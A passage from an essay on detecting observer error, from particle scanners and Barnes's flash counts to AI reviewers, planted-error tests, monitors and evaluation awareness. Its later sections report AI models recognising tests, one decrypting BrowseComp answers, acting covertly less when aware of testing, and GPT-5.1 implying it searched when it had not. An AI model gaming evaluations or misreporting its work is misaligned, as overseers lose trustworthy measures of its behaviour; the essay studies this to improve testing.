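
$$N \times \frac{\bar{p}\,\bar{q}}{\bar{p}\,\bar{q} + \text{cov}(p, q)}$$

The covariance, $\text{cov}(p, q)$, is positive when events that are hard for one scanner tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 0.0625 and both averages are 0.75, so the estimate is 90% of the true number. If the scanners had opposite strengths, the covariance would be negative and the estimate too high.

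The error disappears if the physicists treat easy and hard events separately, as the last row of the table shows. They could do this for difficulties they knew about, such as short tracks. But if neither scanner can see a certain kind of event, it never appears on either list, and no calculation from the lists will reveal it. The physicist Patrick Blackett, whom Creţu quotes, thought that observers had to learn all the known types of event before they could notice an unknown one. A scanner who looks for only a few types of event might score very well on the formula and still miss a discovery.

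### The dispute over automating the scanners

Scanning was expensive. Luis Alvarez, who led the largest bubble chamber group at Berkeley, told a conference that American laboratories spent about $13 million a year on analysing film, including $8 million on technicians' salaries (Alvarez (1966), in *Round-Table Discussion on Bubble Chambers*). He thought laboratories should choose, from the methods that were "good enough", the one that gave the most usefully measured events per dollar. With its original measuring machines, his group would have needed about 1,000 employees to measure a million events a year.

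Alvarez favoured machines that worked alongside people, because he thought people were better at recognising patterns than any computer. On his group's Spiral Reader, an operator could at times measure more than 150 events an hour. To show that the machine was accurate as well as fast, he relied on a visiting physicist who had arrived sceptical and had measured large samples of the same events on the Spiral Reader and on an older machine. The visitor found the new machine just as accurate. Alvarez did not quote his own figures for rejected measurements, since in his experience nobody believed anyone else's.

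Howard White's group in the same laboratory wanted a computer to find the events as well. In *DAPR* (1968), White, Britton and colleagues tested their program on difficult film that people had already scanned, so they could compare its results with the human list. Of 80 events of one type, the program processed about two-thirds well enough for the next stage of analysis. It detected the remaining third, but either missed a track or could not determine which tracks belonged to the event. White's group had designed it to pass on only clean events, and it did not fill the results with false ones.

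That was a respectable result for 1968, but the test had two weaknesses. The group had repeatedly improved the program by studying its failures on the same film, so the program might have done worse on a new experiment. The test also used a human scan as the standard, so there was no way to count the events that the human scanners missed. If the program had found some of those events, it would at first have seemed to be making mistakes.

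The historian Peter Galison (1992) argues in *Fortran, physics, and human nature* that when physicists disagreed about what to leave to technicians and what to give to a computer, they were arguing about what it meant to be a physicist as well as about cost. The efficiency figures could show what a laboratory would lose by replacing its scanners, but they could not settle the argument about what it meant to be a physicist.

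Creţu points out that nobody has established whether employing scanners without training in physics increased or reduced bias in the results. Scanners who do not know which result the physicist hopes for have less reason to see it. They may also fail to recognise something unusual, although two of the Bristol scanners, Marietta Kurz and Irene Roberts, were the first to find the tracks of a pion decaying into a muon, in 1947.

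### How many planted errors reviewers find

A principal can avoid having to estimate $N$ by putting a known number of errors into the work and counting how many the reviewers find. Medical journals tried this long before anyone used AI reviewers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent papers with deliberate mistakes to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The first paper contained nine major errors, and the reviewers found an average of 2.58, or 29%. Training made little difference.

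If two such reviewers missed errors independently, they would find about half the errors between them, and three would find about 64%. Some errors are more obvious than others, so these figures are probably too optimistic.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on AI reviewers in *FLAWS*. They created 713 test cases by using language models to insert errors into research papers, each undermining a main claim. The best of five models, GPT-5, identified the error in 39.1% of cases when it could name up to ten suspect passages. This is not directly comparable with the medical result, because the papers and errors were different and the human reviewers had no set number of guesses.

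*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), by Son, Hong and colleagues, tested AI models on real mistakes instead of planted ones. The test contained 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched an error on the list, so a person would have to read about 16 reports to find one confirmed error. Some of the unmatched reports may have described real mistakes that nobody had noticed.

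In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert bugs into programs and found that models trained to criticise code caught more of them than human contractors paid to review it. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

Developers have since released much stronger models, so the AI figures are a poor guide to how many errors a current model would find. The human figure will probably stay accurate for longer. The average reviewer missed more than two-thirds of the major errors, a lower standard than many people would expect, so an AI reviewer could be very unreliable and still improve on ordinary peer review.

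Planted errors may not resemble real ones. Errors taken from corrected papers are more realistic, but somebody has already caught all of them. Neither kind of test includes errors that reviewers have never recognised.

### Running an AI reviewer many times

An AI reviewer can examine the same work a hundred times without needing the breaks that Powell gave his scanners. If each run has an even chance of finding a flaw, ten independent runs will all miss it less than one time in a thousand.

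Repeating the review helps much less with flaws that the reviewer almost never notices. Suppose a large program contains 100 flaws, and on each run the reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each of the first 50 and a 1% chance of finding each of the others. Ten runs will find nearly all of the first group but only about five of the second. A developer who applied the formula to two of the runs would also underestimate the total. Each run would find about 25.5 flaws and they would share about 12.5, which gives an estimate of 52. After ten runs the developer would have found about 55 flaws, more than the estimate, and might reasonably conclude that none remained, when the code still had about 45.

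Son and colleagues, by contrast, reported that their models rarely found the same errors again over eight runs. This inconsistency makes the models unreliable, but it is less likely to mislead a principal than high agreement between runs, because the principal can see that one run has missed a great deal.

A principal should therefore treat the formula's result as a minimum when the reviewers are copies of one model. Pairing the model with one from another developer, or better still with a human expert, should bring the estimate closer to the true number.

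Chen and colleagues could have used both methods to test the monitor that found 39 cases of cheating in their August study. They could have run a second, differently built monitor on the same records, and the overlap in the cases found would have given a minimum for the number that both had missed. They could also have added records of known cheating. If the monitor had caught 80% of those, the 39 cases would suggest about 49 in total, provided that the planted cheating was as hard to notice as the real cheating.

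## Testing observers without their knowledge

A second observer can show how much the first one misses. A second observer helps less when observers report things that did not happen, because two people who expect the same thing may both report it. James Chadwick in 1927 and Irving Langmuir in 1930 each visited a laboratory whose results they doubted, and tested the people using the apparatus rather than the apparatus itself.

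### Counting flashes in the dark

Many physicists of the 1920s detected single particles as Barnes did, by watching a glass plate coated in zinc sulphide through a microscope and counting the faint flashes. Rentetzi (2003), in *Gender, Politics, and Radioactivity Research in Vienna, 1910-1938*, reports that radioactive contamination produced stray flashes and that observers often missed weak ones. Observers in Cambridge learned to use the outer part of the retina, because the centre of the eye is insensitive to faint light, and they took turns of one minute each.

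An observer had to decide whether a glimmer was bright enough to count. Someone who expected many flashes could, without meaning to deceive, count glimmers they would otherwise have ignored.

Chadwick used Geiger's two-observer formula to measure the efficiency of the Cambridge students. One of his tests used only 10 to 15 flashes a minute, less than half the rate in real experiments, because the two records were hard to match at higher rates. The students also knew about the tests. In 1928 two new arrivals, Hugh Webster and B. W. Sargent, discussed missing flashes on purpose so that Chadwick would not give them years of counting. Hughes reports that they scored only 85% each and decided that cheating was unnecessary.

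### Chadwick in Vienna

Chadwick and Ernest Rutherford had found that alpha particles could knock protons out of the nuclei of some light elements, but not carbon. Hans Pettersson and Gerhard Kirsch, at the Institute for Radium Research in Vienna, reported that carbon gave off protons too. The two groups argued in print for several years before Chadwick went to Vienna in December 1927.

On a Saturday evening Chadwick watched the screen himself and saw no protons from carbon, while two of the Viennese counters found a few. On Monday 12 December he took charge while Pettersson was away for most of the day. He left the apparatus unchanged and the Viennese counted as before, but he decided the order of the settings and ran the counters up and down the scale "like a cat on a piano".

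The settings differed in how much absorbing material lay in the particles' path. A thin absorber let through alpha particles that had bounced off the carbon, and thicker ones let through only protons. Counters who go through the absorbers in order know roughly what should come next, and Chadwick's changes took that knowledge away. He also included intervals in which he cut off the alpha particles, so that nothing could be knocking protons out of the carbon. He sent these results to Rutherford:

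| Setting | Flashes in each 20 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 mm absorber (alpha particles and protons) | 13, 7, 11 | 10.3 |
| 8.3 mm (protons only) | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| 14.7 mm (protons only) | 3, 3, 0, 1, 2 | 1.8 |
| 36.3 mm (protons only) | 1, 5, 1, 0 | 1.75 |
| 76.6 mm (protons only) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Alpha particles cut off | 1, 0, 3, 3, 0, 6, 2, 3 | 2.25 |

If the carbon had been releasing protons, the counters should have seen more flashes with the alpha particles than without them, but they saw slightly fewer. The difference between 2.25 and the averages of 1.5 to 1.8 could be due to chance with such small numbers, so the figures are no evidence of protons from carbon.

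The three zeros are also odd, because stray flashes from a contaminated screen should have appeared behind the thickest absorber as well. If they averaged 2.25 per interval, three empty intervals in a row would happen less than once in 800 tries. The counters may therefore have reported some flashes because they expected to see them, though three intervals are too few to be sure.

The whole table comes from less than ten minutes of counting. Chadwick told Rutherford that the results made it doubtful that carbon gave off much, but did not prove that it gave off nothing. The numbers support little more than that, because random variation could have hidden a small real effect. A second series the next day gave the same result. Pettersson was furious, but Stefan Meyer, the institute's director, accepted the finding, and the two sides agreed to say nothing about it in public.

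Chadwick was not a neutral judge, because he represented the rival laboratory. He also knew the settings while the others counted, so he could have revealed them by accident. A modern trial would usually hide the settings from the person running it as well.

### Who the counters were

Chadwick called the counters "girls" in his letter, and some later writers have treated the women of the Vienna institute as technicians who took the blame for their superiors' mistake. Rentetzi (2004) disputes this in *Gender, Politics, and Radioactivity Research in Interwar Vienna*, finding that women made up more than a third of the institute's personnel between 1919 and 1934 and published at the same rate as the men. Elisabeth Kara-Michailova helped redesign the optical system of the scintillation counter. Marietta Blau developed a way of recording protons on photographic plates, and Elisabeth Rona prepared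 the polonium for many of the experiments. Students often helped with the counting, but the main experimenters counted too.

Rentetzi's correction makes it harder to blame the Vienna results on unskilled labour. A trained physicist may be better at seeing faint flashes, but also knows what the theory predicts and may have a stake in it. In an experiment earlier in 1927, Kara-Michailova had two groups of observers count at the same time, so the institute was already taking precautions. But two groups who know the setting can share an expectation.

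### Langmuir at Columbia

Barnes had already passed Davis's blind tests at Columbia. In some, Davis secretly changed the voltage that set the speed of the electrons, and in others he used a small electromagnet to redirect the alpha particles.

Barnes reported narrow peaks of electron capture that supposedly appeared and vanished within about a hundredth of a volt. Noticing the electromagnet's effect did little to show whether these peaks were real, because that effect was real and large enough for any competent observer to see.

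Langmuir came to the laboratory on 23 April 1930 with Clarence Hewlett, a colleague at General Electric who was developing electrical particle counters. They and Barnes first took turns counting flashes from the same source for two minutes at a time. Langmuir counted between 70 and 87 flashes, Hewlett between 90 and 128, and Barnes 256. What counted as a flash was evidently open to interpretation, since Hewlett had included faint glows from particles that landed outside the field of view and Langmuir had left them out.

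A graduate student named Harvard Hull controlled the voltage, which Barnes normally knew and often chose himself. With the microscope placed so that a high count meant capture, Barnes located a peak at 325.015 volts. Langmuir then began whispering instructions to Hull.

| Voltage | Did Barnes know it? | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 325.01 | Yes | 52 |
| 325.015 | Yes | 107 |
| 325.10 | No | 96 |
| 325.20 | No | 78 |
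| 326.00 | Yes | 37 |

Hull was surprised by the request for 325.10 volts, which should have been well away from the peak. Barnes nevertheless counted almost as many flashes there as at the peak. When he knew that the voltage had moved by a whole volt, his count dropped. Barnes and Hull discussed the results, decided that the peak must have moved, and soon found it again at 325.03 volts.

After lunch Barnes counted 110 and 97 on the new peak and between 48 and 58 with no voltage, knowing each time whether the voltage was on. Hewlett tried the same comparison and counted 25 both times on the peak, and 16 and 22 without the voltage, which he considered no real difference.

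Langmuir next wrote a list that mixed the peak voltage with zero, which Hull was to follow without telling Barnes. He then noticed a flaw. To hold a voltage steady, Hull had to lean over his instrument and keep adjusting it. At zero he had nothing to do, so he opened a switch and sat back in his chair. Barnes was about four feet away, with enough light to see Hull.

Langmuir therefore replaced zero with 320 volts, which was still far from any peak but gave Hull something to adjust. Hull still leaned back during the first run at 320 because he thought precision was pointless there, and Barnes counted 45. Langmuir whispered to Hull to act as though he were regulating the voltage.

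From then on, Barnes's counts at the supposed peak were 47, 58, 60 and 61, apart from a count of 10 that he blamed on the focus. At 320 volts he counted 75 and 91, and gave up on another run because his eyes were tired. He counted 102 at 325.05 volts, slightly off the peak. On average, he now counted more flashes at voltages where there should have been no capture than where there should have been a great deal.

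In *Davis-Barnes Effect*, part of a 1953 talk, Langmuir recalled that Barnes had been getting the right answers by watching Hull, and that Barnes's readings had nothing to do with the voltage once Hull went along with the test. But the counts in Langmuir's letter of May 1930 include only one run in which Hull leaned back while Barnes was supposed not to know the voltage. That is weak evidence that Barnes was reading Hull's posture, though the later runs are good evidence that he was not detecting the peaks.

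Langmuir wrote to Davis that Barnes's counts were "determined wholly by his mental attitude and not by experimental conditions". He did not doubt Barnes's honesty, but he objected to his habit of explaining away any result that did not fit. In the course of the day Barnes had blamed the temperature of the filament, the focus and his own tiredness, without checking whether any of them was responsible.

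Davis could not believe that Barnes had imagined results which agreed so well with theory. They agreed partly because the pair had used the theory to calculate where the peaks should be, then searched nearby. Going from 330 to 900 volts in steps of a hundredth of a volt would have meant 57,000 settings, and ten two-minute counts at each would have taken almost nine years at six hours a day. They never looked at most of the range, so they had little chance of finding peaks in the wrong places.

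Hughes gives the exposure less weight than Langmuir did. He thinks it mainly showed that Barnes counted in a way that experienced laboratories would not have accepted. Barnes did count for six hours a day, when Marie Curie thought two was the limit. But counts that failed to follow the voltage would have been unreliable even from a rested observer. Davis and Barnes also could not confirm the effect when they later repeated the work with electrical counters.

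In *Colloquium on Pathological Science*, Langmuir grouped the Columbia work with N-rays, which the French physicist René Blondlot had announced in 1903. Blondlot and others took a slight brightening of a faint light as evidence of the rays. The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed a prism that was supposed to bend the rays, but the observers went on reporting them as before. Hughes suggests that memory of this episode helps explain why Meyer gave in to Chadwick so quickly.

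### A false signal by agreement

Chadwick and Langmuir humiliated the people they tested. Physicists who search for gravitational waves made such tests less hostile by agreeing in advance that someone would try to fool them.

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as the collision of two black holes. Each LIGO detector in the United States measures them by comparing the lengths of its two four-kilometre arms, and the Virgo detector in Italy works similarly. In a "blind injection", a few authorised people secretly move the detectors' mirrors as a real wave would. Everyone else knows that this may happen, but not when.

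On 16 September 2010 the detectors picked up what looked like two massive objects spiralling into each other. The signal seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. The collaboration spent about six months analysing it, estimated that chance noise would produce something as convincing only once in about 7,000 years, and prepared a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, at a meeting in California, the leaders opened an "envelope" that listed the injections, and the list included the Big Dog.

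The test covered the software that detected the signal, the people who looked for faults in the detectors, the statistics and the internal arguments about whether to publish. The collaboration showed that it could recognise a strong signal and agree on what it was. An injection in 2007 had gone less well. The analysts noticed that signal but did not think it strong enough to announce as a discovery, as the sociologist Harry Collins describes in *Gravity's Ghost* (2011).

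Two blind injections are too few to show how often the collaboration would miss a real wave, so the analysts openly added large numbers of simulated signals to the data to measure this. An injection also cannot show how often people would mistake noise for a wave, because that takes stretches of data with no signal, like Chadwick's intervals with the alpha particles cut off.

Secret tests also have a drawback, because people may put less effort into something that could turn out to be fake. When LIGO recorded its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, many members initially suspected another injected test signal, and the leaders had to confirm that nobody had injected one.

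### Hiding the answer and hiding the test

Barnes and the Viennese counters knew that a visitor was testing them, but they did not know the right answer for each count. Hiding the answers was enough, because Chadwick and Langmuir wanted to find out what the observers could see, and an observer who cannot see an effect will not start seeing it by trying harder.

An assistant who is careless only when unobserved will be careful during a test they know about. To learn how a worker behaves, a principal therefore has to make the test look like ordinary work.

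AI developers need to test both whether a model can spot a flaw in an experiment and whether it would hide a flaw in its own work. In the first case, they can tell the model that it is taking a test, as long as they conceal where the flaw is. In the second, they need a situation that the model takes to be real.

In some ways an AI model is easier to test than Barnes was. Langmuir could use his trick on Barnes only once, since Barnes would have been on his guard the next time. A developer can run the same model repeatedly from the same starting point, with no memory of earlier runs, and change one detail at a time. The equivalent for Barnes would have been to repeat the same session many times, changing only whether Hull leaned back. This advantage does not always extend to the next model, which may learn about a published test from its training data.

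### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and conversation records from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to say which were which. Given a random test and a random piece of real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both people and models were better at recognising tests when the records showed a model working as an agent.

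Being asked directly may have made the models in that experiment look harder for clues. Developers also count how often a model raises the subject unprompted. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the report it published with the model, that the model mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor.

By early 2026, models' ability to recognise tests was making them harder to evaluate. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes preliminary work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model very often said that it was being tested. Apollo therefore did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

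A month later Anthropic reported a more specific kind of recognition in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*. BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On two of 1,266 questions, the model searched for a long time without success, then began to suspect from the oddly specific wording that the question came from a test. Without having been told, it worked out that the test was BrowseComp, then found and decrypted the answers. The wording was a clue for the model, as Hull's chair could have been for Barnes.

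All these counts of spontaneous remarks, including the one from AISI's replays, cover only the suspicions a model writes down, so they are minimums. A falling count could mean that a model suspects less or that it writes its suspicions down less often.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues examined whether recognition matters in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by withholding information from its users, and the rate of covert action in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also mentioned being tested more often. When the researchers altered its written reasoning, it acted covertly less often if the changes made it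 more aware of the test, and more often if they made it less aware. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the model recognising that it was being tested.

Developers cannot assume that a model that recognises a test will always look better than it is. A model that thinks a situation is fictional may do harm because it believes that nobody will suffer. This does not seem to explain the attacks in AISI's incident, because telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not reduce them.

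### What developers do about it

The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic. Petri, the auditing tool in Chen and colleagues' study, generates situations that can contain details no real user would write. In January 2026 Anthropic released a second version of Petri that checks how realistic the auditor's messages are before the model under test receives them.

OpenAI has used real conversations instead, as it explains in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). The company takes past conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the old model's last reply, and has a new model reply to the real user messages. This revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched. The method works best for faults that appear in everyday use. It cannot easily show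 what a model would do with a rare opportunity to cause serious harm, because few past conversations contain one.

Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. They look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use, then weaken it while the model works. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased in some tests, though it generally stayed below that of earlier models.

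It is hard to know whether such a model now behaves as it would in real use, because nobody has the real behaviour to compare it with. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues built a case where the real behaviour was known. They trained a model to write a harmless kind of annotation in its code during tests but not in real use, and taught it that a particular clue always meant a test. When the clue was present, telling the model that it was in real use did not fully remove the habit. Weakening the internal pattern brought its code much closer to what it wrote in real use. This is encouraging, but the researchers had trained the habit in deliberately, and one that arose during ordinary training might be harder to suppress.

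### How much a recognised test is worth

Suppose a developer runs $n$ tests and the model recognises a share $a$ of them. In the worst case for the developer, the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so only the other $n(1-a)$ tests reveal anything. If the developer sees no misconduct at all, a common rule of thumb gives an upper limit for the true rate of misconduct, with 95% confidence:

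$$\text{upper limit} \approx \frac{3}{n(1-a)}$$

If a model passes 1,000 tests and recognises none of them, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate when it doesn't know it is being tested is 0.3%. If it recognises 90% of the tests, only 100 are informative and the limit rises to 3%. A developer who ignored recognition would set the limit ten times too low. If the model recognises every test, even a million clean results set no limit.

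When the developer does see misconduct, the same reasoning can be used to correct the observed rate. If misconduct occurs in 2% of all tests and the model recognises 60% of them, the rate in the unrecognised tests is 2% divided by 0.4, or 5%. Both calculations depend on $a$, which developers can only estimate, and on the unrecognised tests being similar to real use.

When a model recognises most tests, finding no misconduct in them is weak evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. Misconduct in a test is still worth investigating, even if the model recognised the test, because it shows something the model will do under at least some conditions.

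Trials that hide only the answer are much more reliable when the observer suspects a test, and developers could use them widely on AI agents that do research. Suppose an agent has to judge whether safety training made a model more honest by comparing the model's answers from before and after the training. The developer could sometimes swap the labels, or give the agent two sets of answers from the same untrained model and label one of them "trained". An agent that still reports an improvement is responding to the label, as Barnes responded to what he believed about the voltage. Even if the agent suspects a test, it can't tell from that whether the labels are true.

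Whoever sets up such a trial has to remove any cue like Hull's chair. File names, dates and folder order could all show which answers came from which model. Chen and colleagues kept the identity of the held-out benchmark from their agents, but an agent that analyses results usually sees far more of the surrounding files. One way to check for leaks is to remove the answers and ask another copy of the agent to guess the true labels from what is left. The trial is not blind if that copy does better than chance.

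## Deciding when to trust an instrument

In the late 1920s, as physicists lost confidence in people who counted flashes, electrical counters became attractive because a physicist's expectations do not affect them. But somebody still had to decide whether the counter worked. A Geiger counter gives a pulse of current when a particle passes through a gas-filled tube, and the early ones were unpredictable. Patrick Blackett, quoted by Hughes, joked that to make one work "you had to spit on the wire on some Friday evening in Lent". Hugh Webster, who had thought of cheating in Chadwick's flash-counting test, was soon repeating a German experiment with these counters. After about eight months he had made little progress, because he had spent most of that time finding out how each tube behaved.

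Eryl Wynn-Williams, an amateur radio enthusiast at the Cavendish Laboratory, made a more reliable counter by using shop-bought radio valves to amplify the tiny current that an alpha particle produces in a gas. He and two colleagues, Ward and Cave, increased the current about a billion times. Their amplifier also responded to noise and vibration, so they put it in a metal box and hung the box from the ceiling on springs.

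In 1929 the three men measured how many alpha particles a gram of radium gives off each second, and got 3.66 × 10¹⁰. Cave and another colleague had earlier got 3.69 × 10¹⁰. The figures differ by less than 1%, which was good evidence that the new counter counted nearly all the alpha particles. If it had missed one in ten, the result would have been about 10% too low.

The agreement was weaker evidence about the radium standard and about protons. The team measured the strength of its source by comparing it with the laboratory's standard sample of radium, so an error in that standard would have affected every measurement that relied on it. Cambridge also wanted to use the counter for protons, the particles at issue in its dispute with Vienna. A proton produces only about a quarter as much electric charge per centimetre as an alpha particle, so a counter could count alpha particles accurately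 and still miss protons.

Even with the amplifier, people still had to count the pulses. A camera recorded them on about 400 feet of photographic paper, which the team developed in sections and stuck together. Someone then moved the record slowly past their eyes and tapped a key for each pulse. Glossy paper irritated the eyes, so the team switched to matt. Hughes considers the method no less elaborate than flash counting, with its own division of labour. Its great advantage was that a second person could recount the same pulses.

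### How physicists test an instrument

Comparing the new radium figure with the old one was a form of calibration, which means checking an instrument against a known answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes this and several other strategies, drawing on the philosophers Ian Hacking and Allan Franklin. Someone with a new spectrometer, which separates light by wavelength, can check that it shows the known lines of hydrogen before using it on an unknown substance.

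Scientists can also change the object and see whether the reading changes as expected. For example, if they inject fluid into a cell under a microscope, they should see the cell change shape. An instrument that responds to a large change may still be useless for a small one, as Davis's electromagnet test of Barnes showed.

Hacking gives particular weight to getting the same result by a different physical method. For example, biologists see the same pattern of small dense bodies in cells through ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes. These microscopes work in different ways and have different faults, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern.

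Another strategy is to rule out other explanations. When scientists reported electrical discharges in Saturn's rings, they argued that faulty data transmission, lightning and dust could not have produced the signals. This works only for explanations that somebody has thought of. Chance is usually one of the explanations to rule out. In the 1960s, physicists looking for new particles accepted a bump on a graph if chance would produce it at that point only 0.27% of the time. They were plotting so many graphs each year that chance would probably produce some bumps of that size, so they tightened the limit to 0.0064%.

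Physicists can stop checking too soon. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron and stopped looking for errors when they got 1, the value their theory predicted. Many later measurements agreed on a different value.

An instrument's design may even prevent physicists from detecting what they are looking for. One experiment recorded a collision only if it produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Finding weak neutral currents later became the purpose of the experiment, but these do not produce muons, so the physicists would never have detected them without changing that requirement, however well they had calibrated everything else.

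### The experimenter's regress

In 1930 Webster and Norman de Bruyne repeated the Columbia experiment and found no sign of the effect. The effect might not exist, or their counter might be unable to detect it, so Webster badly needed a way to validate the counter. It missed particles when more than 200 arrived in a minute. Webster tested the apparatus in various ways but remained in doubt until news of Langmuir's visit reached Cambridge.

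Scientists could also lose priority by doubting their results too much. Webster had held back his earlier results on a penetrating radiation until he could make them more consistent, and two German physicists published similar work first.

Harry Collins calls Webster's kind of difficulty the "experimenter's regress". A good detector is one that gives the right result. But people who disagree about whether an effect exists also disagree about what the right result is, so they cannot use it to identify good detectors. Repeating the experiment does not settle the matter by itself. Collins (2018) explains in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that experiments depend on tacit skill, and the only reliable way to tell whether someone has done one properly is to look at the result.

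Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves before LIGO. The American physicist Joseph Weber reported that these waves were causing tiny vibrations in large metal bars. Six other experiments found nothing, but Weber's supporters could reply that their detectors were not good enough.

Franklin argues that physicists nevertheless had good reasons to side with the critics. The critics had sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, but Weber's method of analysis could not pick out such pulses. They also tried Weber's method on their own data, in case their own method was missing the waves, and still found nothing. They exchanged data and programs to check each other's work. Weber admitted that a programming error had created false matches between his two detectors.

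Collins replies that people could still have disputed whether the pulses resembled gravitational waves, which nobody had yet detected. He thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer by refusing to accept the pulses as a test. He does not call the critics irrational. According to Cardiff University's summary of his 1981 paper, the dispute ended around 1975 because Richard Garwin, and then others, published firmly negative conclusions from results that were open to interpretation. Weber and his supporters never accepted those conclusions.

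Some of the evidence against Weber did not depend on the known pulses, which Collins is right to call only a stand-in for a real wave. A real wave would shake both detectors at almost the same moment, yet Weber reported matching signals in data recorded four hours apart. A method that detects waves where there cannot be any is unreliable, whatever a wave looks like. Chadwick's counts in Vienna with the alpha particles cut off had been useful for the same reason.

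LIGO's discovery of gravitational waves in 2015 gave physicists an accepted example of a real signal. Collins notes that they can now use an experiment's results to judge whether it is competent, which they could not do in Weber's time.

### Thermometers before there was a standard

The scientists who developed thermometers had no accepted temperatures to compare them with, apart from a few fixed points such as the boiling point of water. Nobody can see temperature directly, so a thermometer shows something else, such as the height of a column of mercury, and a rule converts that into degrees. To find the right rule, they needed to know the true temperature in many cases, which required a thermometer they already trusted. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the "problem of nomic measurement", and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on his book, describes how scientists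 dealt with it.

The choice of liquid made a large difference to a thermometer's readings. If a maker marks the freezing and boiling points of water on three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, and divides the space between the marks into 100 equal degrees, the alcohol thermometer will read 44 and the water thermometer 26 when the mercury one reads 50.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to choose the best liquid for thermometers by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He assumed that the mixture's temperature was halfway between the two, which was 40 on his scale. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But the mixture is halfway only if water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature. John Dalton later rejected that assumption, and nobody could test it without a reliable thermometer.

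Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers that needed fewer assumptions, and published his results in 1847. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree. Regnault therefore varied details that should not matter. When he put mercury in different kinds of glass, the thermometers disagreed more as the temperature rose.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference between the two mercury readings |
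|---|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 °C | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 °C | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 °C | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 °C | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

An air thermometer shows temperature by the pressure of the air inside it. Regnault compared two that held air at different densities, and up to about 340 °C their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. He decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100 °C.

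Regnault had shown that air thermometers were more consistent than mercury ones but, as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out, he had not proved that they were correct. Two thermometers with their marks in the same wrong places will agree. If two types had each passed the consistency test but disagreed, Regnault would have needed another way to choose between them. He could also have kept varying details forever, so he had to judge when he had done enough.

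He even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. This was reasonable because the tubes held little air, so an error there hardly affected the result.

Regnault's test assumes that an object has only one temperature at a time. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can prove this, although people could hardly regard temperature as a real property without assuming it. It is much less clear that a model has only one level of honesty.

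### Whether safety benchmarks agree

AI developers measure alignment with benchmarks, automated audits, AI judges, and probes that read a model's internal activity. All of these measure proxies, so developers, much like De Luc, lack a trusted measurement of the property itself.

Researchers can at least check whether their instruments agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on each of 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, then compared the rankings. If two benchmarks both measure social bias, their rankings should match each other more closely than either matches a ranking by reasoning ability.

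Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same property often agreed only weakly. Among capability benchmarks, those for reasoning often agreed as well with benchmarks for other abilities as with each other, so they may not measure distinct abilities. In some cases a benchmark's format mattered more than its subject, much as the kind of glass had affected Regnault's mercury thermometers.

The most troubling result concerns BBQ, which is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new commercial model. Models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their scores on reasoning benchmarks than to their scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ asks questions about short passages, so a model can probably improve its score by reading more carefully without becoming less biased. A company could train a more capable model, see its BBQ score rise and wrongly conclude that the new model was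 less biased.

Weak agreement between two benchmarks does not show which one is at fault, or that either is. A model may refuse to help with weapons but agree to write insults, so two refusal benchmarks could rank models differently and both be right. Desai and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest that benchmark developers define more carefully what they want to measure.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews about 210 safety benchmarks and finds that only 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. It also finds that 68% test models only on single exchanges, unlike the long tasks that research agents carry out.

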